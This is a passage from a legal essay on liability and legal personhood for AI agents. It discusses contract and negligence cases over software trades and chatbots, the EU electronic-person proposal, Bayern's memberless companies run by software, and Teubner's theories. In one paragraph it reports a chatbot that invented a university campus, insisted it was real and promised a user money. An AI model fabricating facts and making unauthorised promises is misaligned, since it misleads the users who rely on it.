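In countries such as England and the United States, the common law of agency consists of judge-made rules on when one person's acts bind another. Employers also answer for many of the wrongs that their employees commit at work. If an AI agent were an agent or employee under these rules, the neighbour might have a claim against the furniture maker without having to prove that anyone at the company was careless.

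*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard definition of agency from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative American summary of the law. Agency is a relationship of trust that arises when one person agrees that another person will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. Software is not a person in law, so it can't be the "other person". It is also hard to see how software could consent in the required sense, since consenting means taking on duties of loyalty and obedience that the principal can enforce.

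Some lawyers would stretch the definition of an agent to include software. Kolt's notes include a 2009 article by Samir Chopra and Laurence White that proposes agency analysis as the solution to contracts made by artificial agents, and a 2021 article by Matthew Oliver on "Why Algorithms Are Not Agents". A court could in principle apply the rules that bind a principal without requiring the agent to be a person.

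The problem is the same as with restricted agency in Islamic law. The furniture maker could argue that forty tonnes was beyond the software's authority, and unless it had made the software look authorised, the yard would have nobody to claim from. The rule that software is a tool is safer for the yard, because a company can't argue that its tool exceeded its authority.

Kolt instead uses agency law, along with the economic theory of delegation, to understand what can go wrong when people hand tasks to AI agents. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months, but doesn't say which platforms are acceptable, when the agent should report back, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Lawyers and economists have long studied similar problems with human agents, who often know more than their principals and have to interpret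 vague instructions. The furniture maker's instruction to keep the workshop stocked is vague in the same way.

Kolt is less confident about the traditional remedies. Principals usually control human agents by offering incentives, monitoring their work and enforcing their duties. He argues these methods may not work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human could match.

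## Two disputes over what software did: a currency exchange and an airline chatbot

Electronic commerce statutes treat an order from a company's software as the company's own, but judges mostly have to work out for themselves what the company knew or intended when no person was watching the software. The most thorough attempt to do this so far is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned thirteen trades that computer programs made at about 250 times the market price.

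### Thirteen trades in one night

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where people swapped cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that other people always had someone to trade with. Its market-making program took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so the program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. Over the next six days the list of open orders shrank.

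B2C2, another trader on the exchange, used a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The program calculated its prices from the best orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, Boonen set a fallback price of ten bitcoin for selling one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the shortage of orders affected two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine. Quoine's system calculated that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the market rate would have brought it about twelve. The customers didn't own that much bitcoin, so their accounts went negative. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, relying on a term on Quoine's website that made a filled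 order "irreversible".

### What the programmer knew

The judges readily found contracts between B2C2 and the two customers. Everyone had chosen to trade by algorithm, and a contract formed when one program accepted another's offer, even though no human knew about it.

Quoine's main defence was that the customers had mistakenly believed they were buying at close to the market price. In Singapore, one side's mistake makes a contract void if it concerns a term of the contract and the other side actually knew of it. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules, a court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

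Four of the five judges rejected the defence. They held, first, that the mistake didn't concern a term of the contract. Both sides agreed that the programs had worked as intended, so the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down. The majority relied on an 1871 English case about a racehorse trainer who bought oats believing they were old. Such a belief is only the buyer's reason for buying, and it doesn't undo the sale unless the age of the oats was part of the deal.

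The majority also considered what B2C2 had known, in case they were wrong about the term. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the morning, so the judges looked at Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the program. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They also counted anything he learned between then and the trades, because otherwise a trader could discover a fault on the exchange, leave the program running to exploit it, and plead ignorance.

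Boonen passed this test. He had chosen the price mainly to keep his program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had thought such a trade unlikely, had never considered customers with borrowed ether, and didn't know about Quoine's fault. He emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" the next morning, after the contracts had been made.

Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim, though it defeated a separate claim for breach of trust. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, whose price had risen sharply, and had left the damages for a later hearing.

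### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but relied on equity. In his view, the majority's test required Boonen to have foreseen the future, or to have believed that every possible trade at his price would be a mistake. Mance preferred to ask what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen had connections to fifteen exchanges and recognised a breakdown almost at once. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and he reasoned that people who use them don't agree to accept the results of an obvious malfunction.

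The majority answered that the parties had chosen a way of trading in which nobody reviewed the terms before a trade went through, and that they could have bargained for a right to review trades. This argument has some merit, because a trader who may have to give back last night's gains can't safely trade on them, and B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed anything. Mance would have refused to reverse a trade if doing so harmed an innocent third party, but nobody had argued that it would here. On these facts, reversing the trades, as he would have done, seems fairer to me than letting B2C2 keep a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars, although it makes automated trading less certain.

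### When no programmer wrote the choice

The majority's test depends on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. The judges could trace the price back to the instruction that produced it, and then to the person who wrote that instruction. The trial judge, whose approach they adopted, had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

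Suppose the timber yard also uses an AI agent, which accepts the order for forty tonnes of oak. Nobody wrote an instruction to accept it. The model's developers never thought about oak, and the yard's owner only told the agent to sell stock at a good price. A court that asks whether any of them knew that only a mistaken buyer would order so much will nearly always find that none did, and the yard will keep its contract. Commenting on the trial judgment, Low and Mik had already warned that people who trade by algorithm might become immune from the law of mistake. The majority avoided this by looking back to when the software was programmed, but with an AI agent there may be nothing relevant to find at that stage.

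A court could consider the deployer instead, since the majority also referred to "the person running the algorithm". It could ask whether the yard's owner had told the agent to look for buyers' errors, or had noticed that the furniture maker's agent was malfunctioning and let the sale go through. That would cover little beyond deliberate exploitation.

A court could also look to the agent's own records. An AI agent might log that an order looks like an error and still accept it. If a sales clerk had noticed the same thing, a court would normally treat the yard as knowing it. A court could do the same with the log without making the agent a legal person, because attribution can cover information as well as acts. The judges in Singapore had no reason to consider this, since B2C2's program did not detect anything wrong.

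Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't depend on how the software works. Like the optional article on unexpected outputs in UNCITRAL's 2024 model law, it is based on what the other side should have realised.

The majority's point about terms would also cause trouble. Everyone in the Singapore case accepted that the programs had worked as intended, but with an AI agent that might be the main dispute, because an instruction to keep a workshop stocked is vague. If a court decided that the agent had worked as intended, the furniture maker's only mistake would be trusting it, and the company would have to pay for the oak.

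Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, argues that existing contract law is flexible enough to deal with unexpected outputs without a special regime. The Singapore judges managed without one, but they reached opposite results using the same doctrine. The doctrine's flexibility therefore does little to help a timber yard decide whether to cut the wood.

### The airline chatbot

A claim for careless advice doesn't require anyone to have known of a mistake, which makes it easier to bring when software gave the advice. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned such a claim. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement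 fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which allowed no claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduced fare within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund but admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. This is a civil wrong, so Moffatt didn't have to show that the chatbot had made a contract. Moffatt did have to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the information was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. Rivers found all of this proved, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The award was C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.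 (The itemised fares in the decision actually give damages of C$670.88. Two slips in the addition cost Moffatt twenty dollars.)

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was, in Rivers's own words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

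The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. A human employee at the airline's call centre has both capacities, but the airline still normally answers for what the employee tells customers.

The decision is a weak precedent. Rivers decided the case on written evidence, and Air Canada sent in a boilerplate response without the contract terms it relied on. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have been much simpler than today's AI systems.

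### A chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

In December 2025 a Chinese court found a company not liable in a case that looks rather similar. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes how a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university. The chatbot invented a campus and insisted that it existed. It then promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

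The court first found that AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights", as City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn’t have to pay* translates it, and so cannot express an intention that the law recognises. The promise was therefore not the chatbot's own, but it could still have been the company's. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the country's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination", gives the court's reasons for rejecting that as well. The AI could not be the company's agent or messenger because it had no legal status. The company had not used the model to convey its own intention and had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. Liang also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

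Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, says in the same report that the question is really whether AI is an independent subject of civil law. That seems too simple, because the furniture maker's agent isn't a subject of civil law either, yet the furniture maker uses it to place orders, and suppliers can reasonably rely on them. Under the court's other reasons, the oak order would probably bind the company, but a promise by the agent to give the yard's manager a new car probably would not.

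Liang's claim for harm failed too. The court classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so he had to prove fault. The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the chat screen, and it used common techniques to make answers more accurate. Liang also had no evidence of any loss. Neither side appealed.

Chinese courts are likely to keep to this approach. Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 that makes fault the default rule for harm involving AI and places responsibility on the people and companies behind the AI.

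Warnings do not protect companies in every jurisdiction. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defences that users could check the summaries for themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. It treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

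### Whether capacity explains the results

None of these courts gave software the capacity to bear duties or the capacity to act. B2C2's program could not be a party to a contract, so the offers it made were B2C2's. Air Canada's chatbot could not owe damages, so only the airline could. A Hanafi jurist would have reached the same conclusion because neither program had a dhimma.

The two capacities explain why the software was never a possible defendant, but they only redescribe the rest of the result and don't explain who won. Mance and the majority agreed that the programs were not legal actors but disagreed about whether the trades should stand. Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told a customer and the Hangzhou company did not, although neither chatbot had any legal capacity. The results depended on what Boonen knew, whether the customer's reliance was reasonable, how careful the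 company had been, and whether anyone had lost money.

### The shopper and the software company

They don't help either when two companies or people could answer for the same agent. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the federal law and barred its agents from Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

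The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes its central holding, that it is "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon’s computers" when the assistant carries out the user's task. According to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site. Perplexity's computers therefore direct the individual steps, but the court attributed the visit to the shopper who had asked for it.

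For a furniture maker that rents its agent from a software company, this points to the deployer, as the electronic commerce statutes do. The precedent is limited, though, because the court was deciding whether Amazon was likely to win, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the holding rests on the facts presented. A ruling on who accessed a website also doesn't decide who pays if the assistant buys the wrong thing.

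The court also relied on the fact that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", since it needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity. A shopper who asks for a particular item gives much more direction than a furniture maker that told its agent months ago to keep the workshop stocked. The furniture maker might try to argue that the night-time order for oak was the software company's act.

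## The European Parliament's electronic person and the company without members

If the furniture maker and the software company blame each other for the night-time order, the timber yard may not know whom to sue. One solution is to make the machine itself owe the money. The European Parliament made the best-known proposal of this kind in 2017, when it suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons". The American law professor Shawn Bayern argues that people can already get a similar result under existing law by putting software in charge of a company with no owners.

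### Paragraph 59(f)

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a non-binding resolution that asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to look into several ways of compensating people whom robots harm. One of them, in paragraph 59(f), was a legal status that would make at least the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament wanted the Commission to consider this only "in the long run", and paragraph 56 places responsibility on a human, not a robot, at least for now.

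The Parliament was worried about robots that learn from their own experience. Existing law works when a victim can trace the harm to a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. The Parliament thought this would often be impossible with a robot that makes its own decisions. It also thought that machines that choose their trading partners and negotiate terms make the traditional contract rules "inapplicable". That was an exaggeration, since by 2017 most American states had for years treated contracts made by software as contracts made by the software's user.

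Most of paragraph 59 deals with insurance and compensation. Producers or owners would have to insure their robots, as drivers insure their cars, and a fund would compensate victims where there was no insurance. People who paid into the fund could have limited liability in return. Each robot would have a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up who had contributed to its fund and what limit applied to its liability for property damage. The register would serve the same purpose as the notice that a Roman owner hung in front of a shop.

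The Parliament did not want a similar limit for injuries. If the driverless forklift crushed a neighbour's stock, the neighbour might recover only part of the loss, but the law should not reduce compensation for a crushed foot just because a robot was involved.

Lawmakers could set up the insurance, the fund, the register and the limit without creating an electronic person, leaving the furniture maker as the debtor. The proposal also wouldn't have covered the oak order, because the Parliament's description of a smart robot includes "at least a minor physical support". The forklift would qualify, but the restocking agent is only software.

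### A debtor that needs property

An early draft of the resolution, quoted by the ROSE project (2016), referred to electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations". The adopted paragraph mentions only the obligation to pay for damage. An electronic person with duties but no rights would be the reverse of the foetus in Hanafi law, which may stand to inherit but owes nothing. Without the right to own property, the electronic person couldn't pay for the damage.

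The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a panel of lawyers set up by the Commission, argued in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) that a legal personality consisting entirely of obligations is possible in theory but would be useless in practice, because someone who owes compensation needs assets to pay it from. So the electronic person would need at least the right to own its fund, which brings back some of the rights that the Parliament had left out.

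The Parliament was even vaguer about the capacity to act. It suggested "possibly" applying electronic personality where robots make autonomous decisions or deal with other people independently. It didn't say whether a robot could then buy oak in its own name, whether a human would have to approve the purchase, or who would speak for the robot in court.

An electronic person may not need to be able to make transactions just to owe compensation, since an infant in Hanafi law can owe without being able to buy anything. But a robot's fund will run out after a few accidents unless somebody refills it. The experts thought electronic persons would have to acquire assets themselves for their liability to mean much, and lawmakers would then have to decide how these persons could make valid transactions. A status designed only to make robots pay for damage would therefore probably have to let them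 trade as well.

### The open letter

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter to the Commission in March 2018 asking it not to create electronic persons, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed it by April, when Euronews (2018) reported that they called the proposed status "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". By 8 June the letter had 257 signatories.

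UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* includes the full text in translation. The signatories first rejected the Parliament's reason for wanting the status, which was that it would be impossible to prove who was liable for a robot's damage. They thought the Parliament had overestimated robots, partly because of science fiction and sensational press releases. That criticism is weaker now that AI agents do things their developers neither intended nor foresaw. But unpredictable behaviour still doesn't make it impossible to find someone to pay, because lawmakers can hold the deployer liable whether or not anyone could have foreseen the harm.

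The signatories then considered three models for the status and rejected them all. If robots became persons in the way humans are, they would have human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship. If they became persons in the way companies are, they would need humans to represent and direct them. A trust, in which one person manages property for another's benefit, would still need a human trustee.

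The argument about human rights is weak, because the Parliament had proposed a duty to pay compensation, and an entity can owe money without being entitled to a salary or a passport. The argument about companies is better. It raises the same difficulty as the Islamic endowment, which can own a farm but needs a human supervisor to sell the harvest. Bayern's company is an attempt to remove the need for such a supervisor.

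### What the expert group preferred

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. The experts argued that even when a system is fully autonomous, the harm it does generally comes from a risk that an existing person or company created or controlled. Where the law fails to hold that person or company liable, they said, lawmakers should change the rules for people and companies. They took no position on other uses of personality, such as letting an AI system sit on a company's board.

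The experts recommended strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for technology that operates in public places and can typically cause serious harm. In one example, a robot carrying heavy parts leaves its path, rolls out of the factory and hits a passer-by. The passer-by should be able to claim from the factory without showing that anyone there was careless. This case is very close to that of the forklift, although they were less willing to apply strict liability to machines that stay in a confined space.

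They also wanted a company that replaces a human helper with a machine to answer for the machine as it would have answered for the helper. This would fill the gap that agency law leaves when the "employee" is software. A furniture maker, for example, could not reduce its liability by replacing a forklift driver with a program. The rule would help the neighbour more than the timber yard, whose loss is purely financial and comes from a contract.

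### A shield for makers and users

Many critics fear that companies would use electronic persons to avoid paying for harm. In its article on the open letter, Gizmodo reported that critics expected the status to let manufacturers "off the liability hook".

Suppose the driverless forklift is an electronic person with a fund of €50,000, and it does €200,000 of damage to the neighbour's stock. If the forklift is the only debtor, the neighbour loses €150,000. The furniture maker owes nothing, although it chose to use the machine and earned money from it. The greater the expected damage, the more reason the company has to assign the work to a separate debtor with a small fund.

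Something like this happened with the International Tin Council, through which governments tried to hold up the price of tin. The price collapsed in 1985 and the Council could not pay its debts. When its creditors sued the member governments, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Council was a separate legal person and that the debts were its alone, so the creditors had no claim in court against the governments that had created it.

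Courts can sometimes disregard a company's separate personality and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The experts predicted that victims would try to pierce an "electronic veil" in the same way. But courts rarely pierce the corporate veil, so victims can't rely on it.

Supporters of electronic persons can reply that companies also run out of money and leave their creditors unpaid, yet hardly anyone wants to abolish companies. Lawmakers could require a robot to have enough capital or insurance for the harm it might do before it is registered. If the forklift had €200,000 of cover, the neighbour would receive the full amount.

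This reply works only if the required cover is high enough, and company law gives little reason to expect that. Many countries let people form a company with almost no capital, which is hardest on those who never chose to deal with the company, like the forklift's neighbour. Compulsory car insurance, which protects pedestrians without making the car a legal person, is a better model.

The experts used a driverless car to show the same problem. If the car owed the compensation, somebody would have to pay its insurance premiums or give it assets. If the assets were too small, victims would try to claim from whoever benefited from the car. If the assets were large enough to pay what victims receive under existing law, making the car a person would be "a mere formality". I think this is right. Legal personhood might spare a victim from working out which company was to blame, but so would a direct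 claim against an insurer.

### The Parliament changes its mind

The European Parliament rejected legal personality for AI systems in its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It now reasoned that harm from an AI system nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system, and that the law could hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk, even if nobody could trace a particular action to a human decision. The attached draft regulation begins its changes to the law by clarifying that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

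The draft puts liability on operators. The frontend operator, such as the furniture maker, controls a risk that comes with using the system and benefits from its use. The backend operator, such as a software company that keeps updating an agent, continuously shapes how the system works. A victim could claim full compensation from either, and the two would divide the cost according to how much control each had. If product liability law covered the software company, that law would normally apply to it instead. The experts had wanted to put strict liability on whichever operator had more control. The Parliament's version is easier for victims because they don't have to find out how the system works before choosing whom to sue.

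Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would be liable for fault, but the court would presume fault. Whether the forklift counted as high-risk would depend on a list that the Commission would update. The Parliament also rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme.

The change was smaller than it looks, because the Parliament had never asked lawmakers to create electronic persons immediately. But it did settle the question. A resolution on intellectual property from the same day also denied AI legal personality, according to Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future-oriented civil liability framework*. In *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued that the Parliament was wrong, and asked when lawmakers should write new law and when they should amend existing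 law.

### How to make a company without members

While European lawmakers debated a new status, Bayern was looking for one in American company law. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a flexible form of business whose owners are known as members. A private contract, the operating agreement, governs how it makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

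1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement that requires it to act as a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment the software needs and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The company is the legal person, not the software, so the company has the capacity to bear duties. It can own a warehouse, owe the price of oak and be sued. The operating agreement supplies the capacity to act by giving legal effect to what the software decides. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) rests on the idea that an agreement can attach legal consequences to any state of a program that people can observe, much as a contract can make a payment depend on the weather.

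The software doesn't have to be intelligent, as *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) repeats. It could be a simple program that resells computing power. The company would need a way to respond to lawsuits, because a defendant that doesn't reply can lose automatically, but the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to defend it.

Suppose the furniture maker's owner puts the restocking agent in charge of such a company and gives it €5,000. The agent orders forty tonnes of oak at €400 a tonne. The contract is valid and the company owes €16,000, but the timber yard can collect only €5,000. The members of an ordinary LLC wouldn't normally owe the remaining €11,000 either, but a court that suspected abuse could at least consider holding them liable. This company has no members, so the court could consider only the founder, who has left. Bayern's method gives an AI agent both capacities in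 practice, but it includes none of the insurance or funding that the Parliament had attached to its electronic person.

### Would a court allow it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer accepts that a founder can take the first three steps but argues that a court would not let the company survive the fourth. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in his view a company with no members is no longer an LLC.

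Bayern replies that a definition shouldn't override the rules that deal with the situation directly. New York's statute provides for some cases in which an LLC continues after losing its last member, and Virginia's expressly mentions a company that has no members when it begins. These provisions show that an LLC can exist without members for a while, but not that it can do so forever. New York's law and the uniform act that many states follow set a default time limit for finding a new member. This suggests that their drafters had in mind a business whose only owner had died, not one intended to stay ownerless, so a judge could reasonably side with Scherer on this point.

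Bayern also describes ways to reach the same result that are harder to stop, though. A founder could set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would have a member, but no human would control either. An American corporation can't vote its own shares when it holds them through a company it controls, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

Another method keeps human members but makes them powerless. In Bayern's example, a founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Eleven members can therefore block one, and the founder pays twenty members a little more to promise always to vote no. Courts can dissolve a company whose members are deadlocked, but they seldom do, and the software would be running this business without difficulty.

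Only one state would have to allow any of these arrangements, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed. In a shorter defence on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Bayern compares ordinary companies to "a quaint form of artificial intelligence", since they too follow procedures that no single person controls. The comparison overlooks a company's directors, who can notice that an order for forty tonnes of oak is absurd and cancel it, and who can be punished by a court if they commit fraud. Bayern acknowledges that fraud requires human intent and leaves open whether a company run by software would make fraud too hard to police.

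The law professor Lynn LoPucki has a more basic objection, that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. That is a reason for legislators to change the statutes, which Bayern agrees they could do, but it doesn't show that he has misread them.

### Responsibility, identity and "legal agentivity"

Some philosophers would object to an electronic person even if it had plenty of money. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin argue in *Philosophical Reflections on AI Responsibility*, a working paper from the German research institute bidt, that only a being with enough reason, freedom and autonomy can be responsible for anything, and that AI systems will not reach that level in the foreseeable future. They hold this view even if insurance compensates every victim.

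This is a good argument against blaming a machine, and so against giving it capacity for fault. It is much less persuasive against making a machine a debtor, since infants can owe debts under Hanafi law and companies owe money without having minds of their own. If the word "responsible" in paragraph 59(f) is the problem, lawmakers could write "liable to pay" instead.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can abolish them. It recognises non-fictional persons, such as humans, because of facts about their nature, and owes them basic rights such as life and freedom from slavery. The paper calls the status of a recognised non-fictional person "legal identity". The distinction resembles the one between a civil code, which grants capacity by statute, and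 Jiwan's covenant, which every human being is born with.

Alexander and colleagues explain that when a country makes a river a legal person, the person is an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains an object. In the same way, Bayern's LLC is a fictional person, and the software that runs it is still property. If an AI system ever had interests of its own, the LLC's legal personhood would do nothing to protect them.

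Alexander and colleagues worry that treating every future AI system as an object will make the law incoherent. They think courts may be able to handle today's disputes about liability and copyright that way, but ask what will happen when people want to marry their companion robots, leave them an inheritance or set them free. These examples alone don't prove incoherence, because a legal system can consistently refuse to let people marry objects, and people who want to provide for a dog when they die already leave money to a human who will look after it. The argument would be stronger if some AI systems turned out to have the kind of nature that gives humans their rights, but that has little to do with who pays for the oak.

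In *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, Pizzetti (2025) looks for a position between person and object. EU law treats even the most advanced robots as products, and Pizzetti does not want them to have the same dignity as human beings. But he points out that the law has already created narrower kinds of legal subject in response to medicine, for example to protect embryos or regulate the use of dead bodies. He proposes "legal agentivity", a special status that would recognise a sophisticated robot's autonomy in legal transactions while it remained a product.

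The medical precedents show that legal status can come in degrees, but the law protects an embryo that can't do anything, whereas Pizzetti's robot would do things without having the rights of a person. The robot would have some capacity to act and perhaps no capacity to bear duties, a combination that Hanafi theory rules out. This combination could still work for the oak order if the robot's acts created debts for someone else.

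## Partial legal status for software agents: powers without property, duties without rights

A purchasing clerk who orders oak for a furniture maker doesn't owe the price, because a representative's contracts bind the principal. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner wants software to be able to bind a company in the same way, without owning property or owing anything itself. Some other writers would give software duties but no rights, while others would start with property rights because they think duties achieve little without them.

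### Software that signs for someone else

Electronic commerce statutes treat the oak order as the furniture maker's own act, and most German civil lawyers agree. Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (digital legal subjects), calls this an untenable fiction, since nobody at the company decided to buy forty tonnes and the company had delegated that decision to software. Some of his opponents argue that free will and human dignity rule out any legal status for algorithms. Teubner answers that if delegating decisions to algorithms violated the constitution, lawmakers would have to ban it rather than allow it and pretend no delegation had taken place.

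In his scheme, the agent itself makes the declaration that forms the contract, but in the furniture maker's name. For this, it needs only the legal capacity to represent someone. It doesn't need the capacity to own the oak or owe the price, because the furniture maker, as principal, does both.

Teubner answers the objection that a binding declaration requires some awareness of making one. He says Germany's Federal Court of Justice no longer treats this as a question of psychology. The court asks whether other people may take the behaviour as binding, and whether the person who made the declaration should have realised this. He thinks developers can build knowledge of such social norms into a program. The oak order passes this test easily, since any timber yard would take an order with a quantity and an agreed price as binding.

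Teubner would give this capacity only to software that makes decisions under uncertainty. The software must choose between alternatives by balancing several criteria, and its programmer must be able to correct its behaviour but not to predict it or explain it afterwards. The restocking agent would probably qualify. B2C2's trading program would not, because its designer had specified the price that caused the trouble. Oddly, legal capacity would then depend on how well programmers understand their software, so an agent could lose its capacity after a breakthrough in explaining AI decisions.

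This is no better for the timber yard than the existing rule and may be worse, because a representative, unlike a tool, can exceed its authority.

### What Teubner would do about harm

Teubner's proposal has more to offer people who suffer harm. He distinguishes three risks and suggests a different rule for each.

The autonomy risk is that software makes a bad decision even though everyone who built and used it behaved properly. Suppose the furniture maker's agent also schedules deliveries, and sends a hotel's new beds to the wrong city. If a human dispatcher had done this, section 278 of the German Civil Code would make the company answer for the dispatcher's breach of contract. But on the prevailing view, software can't be a helper under this section, so the company owes nothing if it shows that it broke no duty itself, and the hotel bears the loss. Teubner would classify the agent as a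 helper, arguing that a company shouldn't escape liability by giving a human's task to software.

Teubner would apply a similar rule outside contracts, making the operator liable for the agent's unlawful decisions even if the operator had done nothing wrong. Many German lawyers would prefer a new form of strict liability, like the existing rules for dangerous installations. Teubner thinks they have misunderstood the risk, because those rules deal with lawful activities in which a thing may physically go wrong, while the danger of an AI agent is that it decides wrongly. On this view, brake failure in a driverless forklift is a familiar technical risk, but the forklift choosing a route through the neighbour's stock is the new kind.

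The distinction affects who gets compensated. German strict liability usually doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a competitor who lost customers because an agent spread false claims about its products. Teubner's rule would cover that loss, but the victim would have to show that the agent's decision was unlawful, which strict liability doesn't require. In cases about reputation or unfair competition, a court can only decide whether a decision was unlawful by weighing the interests on both sides.

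The association risk arises when a person and a program work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. A purchasing manager might spend a week refining an order with an agent, changing the agent's quantities while it changes the manager's prices. Teubner would treat the two as a single human-machine association and their combined acts as one act, which could create both contracts and liability. He acknowledges that nobody has tried this. Such an association has no bank account either, so somebody would still have to pay on its behalf.

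The network risk arises when many programs affect each other and nobody can tell which of them acted or caused the harm. Teubner thinks legal personality stops being useful here, because there is no identifiable actor to give it to. He proposes instead that the state define a risk pool and make everyone whose activities fall within it liable for the harm. This resembles the common fund that Saparwadi and colleagues proposed, except that membership would be compulsory. The pool is the most useful of Teubner's rules for a victim who can't trace the cause, and it works without giving software any legal status.

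In *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht*, a study of autonomous and interconnected systems, Linardatos (2021) addresses the same difficulty and asks whether an "ePerson" could channel liability, which means sending every claim to one debtor so that victims don't have to work out whose software failed. This would help the timber yard only if somebody had given the ePerson enough money to pay the claims. The European Parliament's electronic person had the same problem.

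### A halfway status and its German precedents

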